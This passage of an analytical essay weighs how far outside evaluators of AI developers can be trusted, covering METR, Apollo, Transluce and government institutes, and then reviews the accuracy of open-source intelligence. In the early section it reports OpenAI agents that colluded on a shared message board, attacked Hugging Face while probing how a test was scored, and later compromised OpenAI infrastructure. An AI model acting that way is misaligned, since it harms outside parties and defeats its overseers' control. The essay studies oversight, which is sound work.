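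The evaluator's favourable reports would be much weaker evidence of safety. It would give them to 60% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, so a favourable report would lower the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only to 3.2%, instead of 1.2%. A board that suspects an evaluator of protecting its access should therefore be more sceptical of its favourable reports than of its warnings.

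A developer's right to veto publication has a different effect. Suppose the nonprofit reports honestly, but the developer blocks half of the warnings and lets every clean report through. The published reports are as reliable as they would be without the veto. If a report never appears, the developer must have blocked a warning, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 40% ÷ 5% = 8, the same as a published warning. But the board can only conclude this if it knows the test took place. Evaluators can help by announcing an assessment before they have any results.

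### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then worked inside OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

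The investigators could not have established this from public evidence. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 complete transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running AI models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The credits paid for research, not salaries, so they were less of a temptation than a fee of the same size, but they were still a large contribution from the company under investigation. The three investigators could not read all the material, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

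The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days, after they asked how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out gaps. The extra time improved the report. The investigators had assumed that a term in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They might have published the mistake if they had been there for only two days.

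OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry or what it planned to fix. A minister can use their report as evidence of what the agents did in those weeks, but not as evidence that OpenAI responded well.

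Under the agreement, the investigators could outline the scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from redactions mentioned in the text. Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence is missing, but have to trust the investigators about its importance.

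OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their main claims and conclusions.

There is good reason to believe the footnote, because an evaluator's reputation depends on its independence and it admits this against its own interest. But readers can't tell from it how different the report would otherwise have been. The main finding is unflattering to OpenAI, so any softening probably affected the tone and emphasis more than the facts. A board should therefore rely more on the report's account of what the agents did than on its praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

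### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuous access to the company, much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR this access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

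METR had been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR conducted about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

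METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed this disclosure, and the report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check whether each redaction was necessary.

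The written terms for an earlier METR review looked much worse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one of Anthropic's own reports, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

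A contract that gives an evaluator stronger rights does not necessarily give the public more evidence. Deeper access may help an evaluator such as METR reach a better conclusion but leave it unable to publish the evidence. Readers must then decide how far to trust METR's judgement, because outside experts have less evidence with which to check its reasoning. A minister might be able to read the redacted material in confidence, but a bank that buys Anthropic's models probably could not.

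Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

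The arrangement has the same basic weakness as the old system in Gujarat, because the company chooses and pays its assessor. Accenture could survive the loss of one client more easily than a small pollution auditor could. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology. A bank that was already using Accenture to install an AI model should ask whether the firm would be willing to advise against using the model.

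### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had pilot agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

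Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether they may. OpenAI must also approve each team member. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks.

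Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the people who control them and whether anyone would notice. METR is studying one very large training run for signs of misbehaviour and can set its own priorities within that run.

| Evaluator | What the developer lets it see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Transcripts and messages from dates OpenAI chose | OpenAI could redact anything not public, except the outline of scope and terms |
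| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, tools and staff, much as an employee would | Anthropic has no veto but can redact non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Results on released models only, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | Two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

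The restriction to released models limits what evaluators can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks may come from models that a company is still using only internally. Transluce will study at least one such model but cannot publish the results. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question executives about them. Outsiders will not be able to judge whether the committee responded adequately, because they will not see the findings.

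Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo has to leave this out unless it can find it in the logs or OpenAI confirms it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents one employee's misunderstanding from being published as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence from its own staff.

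Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These rights make readers less likely to mistake a narrow investigation for a thorough one. Both organisations also announced their pilots before they had results, so people will notice if a report never appears.

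Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the bank's board should not treat it as an independent opinion on whether they are safe.

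The other assessors also have their own interests. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several joint research projects, and its website promotes a monitoring tool called Watcher. An organisation with such a product may gain from public concern about the behaviour the product detects. This would tend to make its warnings more frequent, while the wish to keep working with OpenAI would tend to make them milder. Nobody can tell from the agreement alone which influence is stronger.

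### Social ties, small teams and access that can end

The writer SE Gyges (2026) thinks METR cannot hold Anthropic to account. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* starts with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work by accountancy's standards.

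Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It once funded the organisation that METR later separated from. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects this money was always likely to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

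These facts show that METR lacks the independence required of a financial auditor, but they do not show that it has changed a finding to please anyone. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 is some evidence that METR's staff can disagree with the company in public, but it is limited because friends can criticise each other's work and still avoid the most damaging questions. People in the same professional circle may also share assumptions that neither side thinks to test, which would make their errors correlated.

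Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same auditors became much more truthful under the new rules. But random assignment also stopped plants from choosing an auditor they knew, so the experiment doesn't show that better incentives can overcome an existing friendship.

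A second objection is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The record so far suggests that a few people can answer a well-defined question. Three investigators established the main facts of the Hugging Face attack, and the equivalent of two and a half people produced a rough estimate of Anthropic's progress. A team of that size could not monitor everything a large AI company does. If METR does not mention a problem at Anthropic, a board should first ask whether anyone was looking for it.

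Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, who also has legal powers that METR lacks. METR's right to publish partly makes up for this, because METR could embarrass Anthropic by announcing that it had been shut out. This protects METR better against sudden expulsion than against a gradual loss of access in which each refusal looks reasonable. OpenAI's pilots have similar limits. They last a fixed time, and the fuller assessment by Transluce in early 2027 is only an agreed intention.

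Some evaluators accept part of this criticism. Transluce states that embedded assessment cannot replace other forms of oversight. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack, goes further in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim and a settled way to check it, and companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI usually offer neither. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be open, because people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they cannot inspect.

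If Cotra is right, a perfectly independent evaluator with full access would solve only part of the problem. An honest evaluator could still be wrong, and other researchers would need to see the evidence to find the mistake. This makes Anthropic's redactions more harmful than they would be in an ordinary audit, where everyone already agrees on the method.

### Minimum conditions and a clearinghouse

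The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate. Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators did the same, a board could compare their reports without having to interpret a differently worded description of the terms in each one. METR's redaction statements already do something similar. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

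But disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. The regulator in Gujarat knew that factories chose and paid their auditors, and the reports were still unreliable. Such a standard helps readers most if it leads them to discount weak assessments, or if evaluators refuse work that falls below the minimum.

A more ambitious proposal is a clearinghouse that would collect money from AI companies in a common fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. This would reproduce two of the four changes made in Gujarat, assigning auditors and paying them from a central pool. No company could reward a lenient evaluator with another contract, and evaluators would not have to rely on free tokens or on donors with investments in AI.

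AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat had pollution auditors, so the clearinghouse could not draw names at random. It would have to match an evaluator's skills to the problem and exclude people with close ties to the company. Someone would also have to appoint the people who run it. If the largest AI companies controlled the fund, they could collectively favour lenient evaluators even though no single company chose its own.

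The clearinghouse would also need power over access, because a company that no longer controlled the fee could still limit the evidence by deciding what its assigned evaluator saw. The clearinghouse could require member companies to give every evaluator the same minimum access, and an independent panel could settle disputes about redactions. The clearinghouse might also pay a second team to repeat a random sample of tests, as the agencies did in Gujarat. The company would have to keep a copy of the version that the first team tested, so that a model update didn't spoil the comparison.

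Legislators have so far adopted little of this. Under both the Illinois law and the White House accord, companies still choose their own auditors. California's ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest form of bribery, but an auditor paid a flat fee could still lose next year's work for reporting honestly, as auditors could under Gujarat's old system.

### Who can silence a government institute?

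Government institutes avoid the most obvious conflict of interest because they do not depend on fees from AI companies, but they do depend on politicians. CAISI's parent body, NIST, is part of the Department of Commerce and gets its budget from Congress. In the UK, ministers control the institute's budget and priorities. A change of leadership can therefore change what an institute studies. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* mentioned reports that CAISI would get a new director, Chris Fall.

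Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025, when their governments renamed them and put more emphasis on national security. This shows that elected governments can redirect an institute without first persuading its scientists, though it does not mean that either institute has altered a result. If an institute has published nothing about a danger, the reason may be a minister's priorities rather than anything its scientists found.

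Governments also have interests in the outcome. A minister who wants AI companies to build data centres in the country may prefer a mild report, while one who wants new powers over AI may prefer an alarming one. An institute's staff would struggle to publish a report if the minister in charge objected. Parliamentary committees and freedom-of-information laws offer some protection, although these laws usually exempt national security and commercial secrets.

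Developers can also influence the institutes, since both institutes need companies' consent to test models before release. An official who expects to need access to the next model has some of the same reasons to be tactful that METR had with OpenAI. A government could remove this pressure by creating a legal right of access, like the one bank supervisors have, but it would then control both the evidence and its publication.

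Political control matters more to the bank's board, which sees only what the government publishes, than to a minister who reads the institute's full report in private. The board can ask the institute whether it tested the version on sale, and whether the developer or the government removed any findings before publication. A confidentiality agreement may prevent officials from answering, so their refusal is weaker evidence of bad news than a refusal from the developer, which is free to release its own results.

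## How accurate has open-source intelligence been?

Monitors of AI companies borrow many of their methods from open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly or commercially available information such as satellite images, documents and social media. Researchers outside government have used it for years to study weapons programmes and wars. In some cases, a court, better images or a government's admission later showed whether they were right.

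Nobody has compiled a complete tally of open-source intelligence (OSINT) claims, so their overall accuracy rate is unknown. In Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*, the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 17 major groups or players tracking illicit nuclear activity alone, a mix of professors, hobbyists, companies, campaigners and former officials. She found much of their work pathbreaking and some of it wrong. The cases below are famous, so they can show how OSINT succeeds and fails but not how often.

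Official intelligence has no reliable accuracy rate either. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes a 1951 British review of 36 assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers judged that 25 had proved correct, three were wrong and eight were "not yet proved incorrect". The success rate is 89% excluding the unresolved eight and 69% counting them as failures. Neither figure includes the Berlin blockade or North Korea's attack on South Korea, which the committee that produced the assessments had missed completely. In a more recent study of Canadian government analysts, false alarms made up 7% of forecasts and missed events 5%, but only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to judge. The CIA tried to work out its "batting average" in the 1950s and gave up.

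### The fire at Natanz

On 2 July 2020, a fire broke out at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. Iran's atomic energy agency said the "incident" had affected only an "industrial shed" under construction. The same day, two outside analysts identified the building as a new plant for making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Gambrell (2020), in *AP report*, describes their evidence. An American fire-detecting satellite placed the blaze in the north-west corner of the compound. Iranian state media published photographs of a scorched two-storey brick building with a ruined roof. Fabian Hinz, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, matched the location to the centrifuge plant using satellite images and an Iranian state television programme about the plant. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, which had identified the building from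 satellite images during construction, reached the same conclusion.

Three days later, Iran's spokesman admitted that the fire had caused significant damage to a centrifuge assembly centre and could slow the production of advanced centrifuges, according to DW's *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility damaged in fire* (2020). Iran had first played the fire down, and the admission went against its interests, so it is strong evidence that the analysts had identified the right building.

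The cause was harder to establish. On 8 July, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, reported a possible crater at one corner of the building and wrote that the explosion "may well have involved an explosives device". They soon combined a sharper new image with earlier ones to view the site in three dimensions, and the crater now looked more like a pile of rubble. On 9 July, *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) moved the likely centre of the blast to just inside the building and added that a gas pipe might have exploded through an accident, a planted device or a cyberattack. In August, Iran's atomic agency blamed sabotage, which fits the original suspicion but does not show that the images had been enough to support it.

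Satellite images had also contradicted Iran's account of an explosion near Tehran a week before the Natanz fire. Iran blamed a gas leak at the Parchin military base, but the images showed that the damage was at the Khojir missile plant, according to USIP's *Mysterious explosions rock Iran*. In both cases, outsiders could check the location much more easily than the cause.

### China's missile silos

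In the summer of 2021, Lewis and Eveleth announced in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that China was building about 120 silos for intercontinental missiles in the desert near Yumen. Eveleth had found them in images from the satellite company Planet. Large temporary shelters covered the construction sites, which stood about three kilometres apart. The same kind of shelter had appeared at a Chinese missile training area, where parts of a silo were visible outside it. Some Yumen images taken before the shelters went up also showed round holes.

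Officials said little at first. According to the Press Herald, a Pentagon spokesman would not discuss the images but noted that the department had already warned about China's growing nuclear forces. China's foreign ministry did not answer questions. The editor of the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, advised the government neither to confirm nor to deny the report. Liu and Huang wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese military observers had dismissed the report, arguing that silos were obsolete and too easy to attack. Others, including some Chinese media, suggested that the sites were wind farms.

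Within two months, other analysts had found two more fields. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group, announced one near Hami on 26 July. A US Air Force research institute published the other on 12 August, as Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* records. The US military command responsible for nuclear weapons then confirmed that it believed the sites were silos, not wind farms, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*.

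The Pentagon had a stake in the question, because a Chinese build-up strengthened its case for expensive new American weapons. Better evidence came when China took the shelters down. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes more than 40 uncovered sites, many with what looked like a silo hatch, small auxiliary buildings and a wide access road for missile trucks. The federation had also looked at real wind farms with similar spacing and found their structures much smaller and quite different. It still called the silos "suspected" and warned both its readers and itself against confirmation bias.

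Some of Lewis and Eveleth's details held up less well than their main finding. They first said that construction began after February 2021, then found earlier work in older images and corrected the date to March 2020. They also thought the silos were probably for DF-41 missiles, but in December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with older DF-31-class missiles.

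Lewis also leaned towards the view that China would build more silos than missiles and move the missiles around so that an attacker would not know which silos to hit. Eveleth was neutral. The question is still open, since the three fields can hold up to 320 missiles. Outsiders cannot check even the Pentagon's figure of 100. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the federation watches the fields regularly and has not seen enough to corroborate that figure, but that the Pentagon may have used informants or intercepted messages.

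### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Less than four months later, Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) traced a Buk, a vehicle that launches anti-aircraft missiles, to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. Bellingcat is a group of investigators and citizen journalists who work mainly from open sources.

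Its investigators began with photographs and videos of a Buk moving through territory held by pro-Russian separatists on the day of the crash. They matched buildings and roads to satellite maps to find where each picture was taken, and estimated the time from the shadows. Local people had posted messages about the convoy from about noon, hours before the crash, so nobody could have invented those messages afterwards to explain it. In a video that Ukraine's interior ministry released the next day, the Buk was missing at least one missile.

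To find out where the Buk had come from, the investigators collected 16 videos of a Russian military convoy that had driven from Kursk towards Ukraine in June. Soldiers' posts on social media linked the convoy to the 53rd Brigade. One Buk, which appeared in eight of the videos, had the same paint marks in the same places as the Buk in Ukraine and the same pattern of dents along its side. The investigators also checked other Russian and Ukrainian Buks, and none matched as well.

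Russia's defence ministry said the video of the Buk with the missing missile came from a town under Ukrainian control, citing a billboard in the background. Bellingcat located the scene in separatist-held Luhansk and published a resident's photograph of the same billboard, so readers could check the ministry's claim.

The official investigation took much longer. In May 2018, prosecutors and police from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine announced that the Buk came from the 53rd Brigade. Meduza's *International investigators confirm what Bellingcat already discovered* (2018) notes that Bellingcat had already named that brigade. According to the investigators' statement, reproduced in bpb's *Dokumentation* (2018), they had compared a "fingerprint" of features on the Buk with many pictures of Russian and Ukrainian vehicles. Bellingcat had used much the same method on some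 of the same images. The agreement is therefore good evidence that Bellingcat compared the vehicles correctly, but the two findings are not fully independent.

The Dutch court that tried four suspects over the downing of flight MH17 had more evidence than the photographs and videos. District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court 17 November 2022 judgment* (2022) also lists intercepted telephone calls, phone mast data, a protected witness, satellite images, and fragments from the wreckage and a crew member's body. The judges had no doubt that a Buk missile fired from a field in separatist territory had hit the plane. They convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth. The court also found that the Buk came from a Russian military base, according to PBS's *Dutch court convicts 3 for 2014 downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine*.

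Much of the court's evidence came from Ukraine's security service, which had an obvious interest in blaming Russia. In the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges say the prosecutors had always acknowledged where this material came from and had taken steps to verify it. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down the plane and for adding to the families' suffering by denying involvement and obstructing investigations. The Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) summarizes the ruling.

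Bellingcat did less well with a more technical method. In 2015 it argued that Russia had doctored satellite images of the area, relying partly on a technique that looks for uneven compression in a digital picture. Jens Kriese, a German specialist in image forensics, told *Der Spiegel* that the technique was subjective and could not prove the images had been doctored. Few readers could judge a compression analysis for themselves the way anyone can compare two photographs of a dented vehicle.

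### Counting civilian deaths in Iraq

Outsiders have also contradicted Western governments. The American-led coalition that bombed the Islamic State group in Iraq reported that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes there, or about one in 157, had killed civilians. In "The Uncounted" (*The New York Times Magazine*, November 2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal estimated the rate at one in five, 31 times as high.

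The two journalists had visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq. They based their estimate on 103 strikes in three areas, where they tried to find every strike instead of starting from reports of deaths. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, relatives and local officials, photographed bomb fragments and used satellite images to map the damage. Most of this was reporting on the ground rather than OSINT in the strict sense, but neither journalist needed official standing or secret information to do it.

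At the coalition's rate of one in 157, fewer than one of the 103 strikes in these areas would have killed civilians on average (103 ÷ 157 ≈ 0.7). Khan and Gopal found about 20, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain. The three areas may have been unusually dangerous for civilians, however, so the rate for all 14,000 strikes could have been well below one in five and still far above the official figure.

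Nobody has settled the true rate, but the coalition accepted responsibility for the strike at the centre of the article, which killed four members of Basim Razzo's family in Mosul. It had posted a video of the attack online and described their homes as a car-bomb factory. In 2021, Khan and *The New York Times* published an investigation of more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian deaths. The assessments showed repeated intelligence errors and very few visits to the bombed sites. They support the claim that the official count was much too low, but they don't confirm a particular number.

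### Three thousand warheads

In 2011, Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most estimates were between 80 and 400. Karber and his students had spent three years studying a network of military tunnels that Chinese media said was about 5,000 kilometres long. They translated documents and examined satellite images, but also used blogs and a television drama about Chinese soldiers.

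The tunnels in China were real, but the students could not see what was inside them, and the figure of 3,000 warheads was not based on a count. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced it to 1990s posts on an internet discussion group. Other specialists pointed out that China had probably not produced enough plutonium for that many weapons. In 2012, the head of US Strategic Command said he believed China had several hundred warheads, in line with existing intelligence.

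Outsiders have never been able to count China's warheads directly, but later official estimates make the number Karber suggested for 2011 very unlikely. Korda reports that the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, after years of rapid growth. That is still only about a fifth of Karber's number.

The government did not accept the study's mistaken conclusion, but the study still had consequences. According to Defense One, it led to congressional hearings, and Pentagon officials spent time rechecking and defending estimates that were already accurate.

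### The wrong suspects in Boston

After two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, thousands of people on Reddit and elsewhere searched photographs of the crowd for anyone who looked suspicious. They circulated pictures of several innocent people, and the *New York Post* put two of them, a teenage runner and his friend, on its front page.

On 18 April, the FBI released images of two suspects without naming them. Reddit users thought one looked like Sunil Tripathi, a university student who had been missing for a month. That night, people on Twitter falsely claimed the police had named him over their radio, and some journalists repeated the claim. By morning, the police had identified the bombers as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, using fingerprints to identify Tamerlan, the elder. On 23 April, members of Brown University's rowing team spotted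 Tripathi's body in the water in Providence, Rhode Island. He had nothing to do with the attack, and Reddit apologised to his family.

The volunteers had plenty of photographs, but searching that many faces produces false matches even when everyone is careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that they examined 10,000 faces, and that the two bombers and 1% of the innocent people looked suspicious. They would flag about 100 innocent people along with the two bombers, so each person flagged would have only about a 2% chance of being guilty. Tripathi's resemblance to a blurred picture was even weaker evidence, because anyone in the country could have resembled it. The many posts naming him added almost no evidence, since most people were repeating one another.

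### An official failure

Governments with secret sources can fail just as badly. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. These judgements helped to justify the invasion in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

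Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for ordinary rockets, and they were right. The claim about mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested mainly on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had been unable to question directly before the war. He later admitted making it up.

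The classified assessment recorded some of the disagreement, but the public version left out much of it and stated several conclusions with more confidence, so outside experts had little chance to test the reasoning. Two weeks before the invasion, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could visit the sites, told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The assessment had official status and drew on secret evidence, but it still relied on a weak source and a poor inference.

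### Forecasting tournaments

The closest thing to a controlled comparison between outsiders and intelligence analysts comes from forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament on questions such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers who used public information. Intelligence analysts, who could use classified material, answered many of the same questions by trading on the outcomes in a prediction market.

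Researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. A perfect score is 0. In the version the project used, someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In a 2016 comparison by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, the best combination of the volunteers' forecasts scored about 0.15, and the analysts' market scored about 0.23. For yes-or-no questions, this is roughly the difference between always giving the correct answer a 73% probability and always giving it 66%.

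Newspapers and books often report this result as proof that amateurs beat spies by about 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, disputed that reading in 2022. The volunteers' score came from a statistical method that gave more weight to the better forecasters and made the combined forecast more extreme. The analysts' score came from a market with little trading, and forecasting there was not their main job. So at least some of the gap may come from how the organisers combined the forecasts. It is also unclear how much secret information the analysts used.

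The market's score also doesn't show how accurate written intelligence is. In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that the market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary reports on the same questions. But the reports seldom gave numerical probabilities, so other analysts had to estimate them from the text. The psychologist David Mandel argued that it was too soon to draw a conclusion, because those analysts may have misjudged the reports.

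The tournament shows that well-organised outsiders can compete with people who have secret information when the questions are short-term and have clear answers. It is weaker evidence about the kind of OSINT used at Natanz and Yumen, where analysts were trying to identify something that already existed rather than predict an event.

### What separated the hits from the misses

The successful investigations mostly concerned things a camera could record. Riehle makes a similar point about official intelligence, where physical facts such as a missile's range are among the easiest to get right and to check afterwards, while human decisions are much harder. Several OSINT cases contain both an observation and a further inference, and the two often differed in accuracy.

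| Case | What outsiders could observe | What they inferred | What happened to the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Which building had burned | A bomb may have caused it | They added other causes a day later, and Iran eventually blamed sabotage |
| Yumen | About 120 similar construction sites | They were silos, probably for DF-41 missiles | Silos confirmed, but the Pentagon reports DF-31 class missiles |
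| MH17 | Matching marks on a Buk in Russia and in Ukraine | The Russian military had supplied it | Official investigators and a court agreed |
| Chinese tunnels | A large tunnel network | It might hide up to 3,000 warheads | Almost certainly wrong |
| Boston | A resemblance between two faces | The missing student was a bomber | Wrong |

A long chain of inferences can be weak even if every step seems likely. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a structure is a military tunnel, 80% sure that such a tunnel would hold missiles, and 50% sure how many it would hold. The chance that all three judgements are right is only 38% (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5). A reader who checks the satellite image and finds the tunnel confirms only the most certain step.

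Open-source analysts can misidentify what they see. Defense One reports that amateurs mistook a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site, and the round foundation of a hotel for the start of a secret nuclear facility. Lewis and Eveleth avoided this problem because they had seen the same shelters at a known missile site. The subjects of an investigation can also learn to hide information. One analyst used objects in a North Korean photograph to measure a nuclear device and find the building it was in. The next picture of a warhead showed an otherwise empty room, though nobody knows whether his work was the reason.

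Different types of data helped when each could have exposed a mistake in the others. At Natanz, a heat sensor, official photographs and a television programme all pointed to the same building. If Hinz had misread the satellite image, the programme would probably have shown a different place. In Boston, the photographs, posts and supposed radio message came largely from people reacting to the same rumour, although they seemed like separate evidence.

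Publishing the evidence let rivals find mistakes in it, even rivals with no more official standing than the source. In 2015 an Iranian opposition group that wanted to stop a nuclear agreement announced that a company called Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility in its Tehran basement. According to Defense One, Lewis's team showed within a week that the evidence was false. The basement was too small for the machinery, satellite images showed no suitable ventilation or power supply, and the group's photograph of a lead door came from a commercial website. The team also found someone who had visited the company, which made secure documents such as identity cards.

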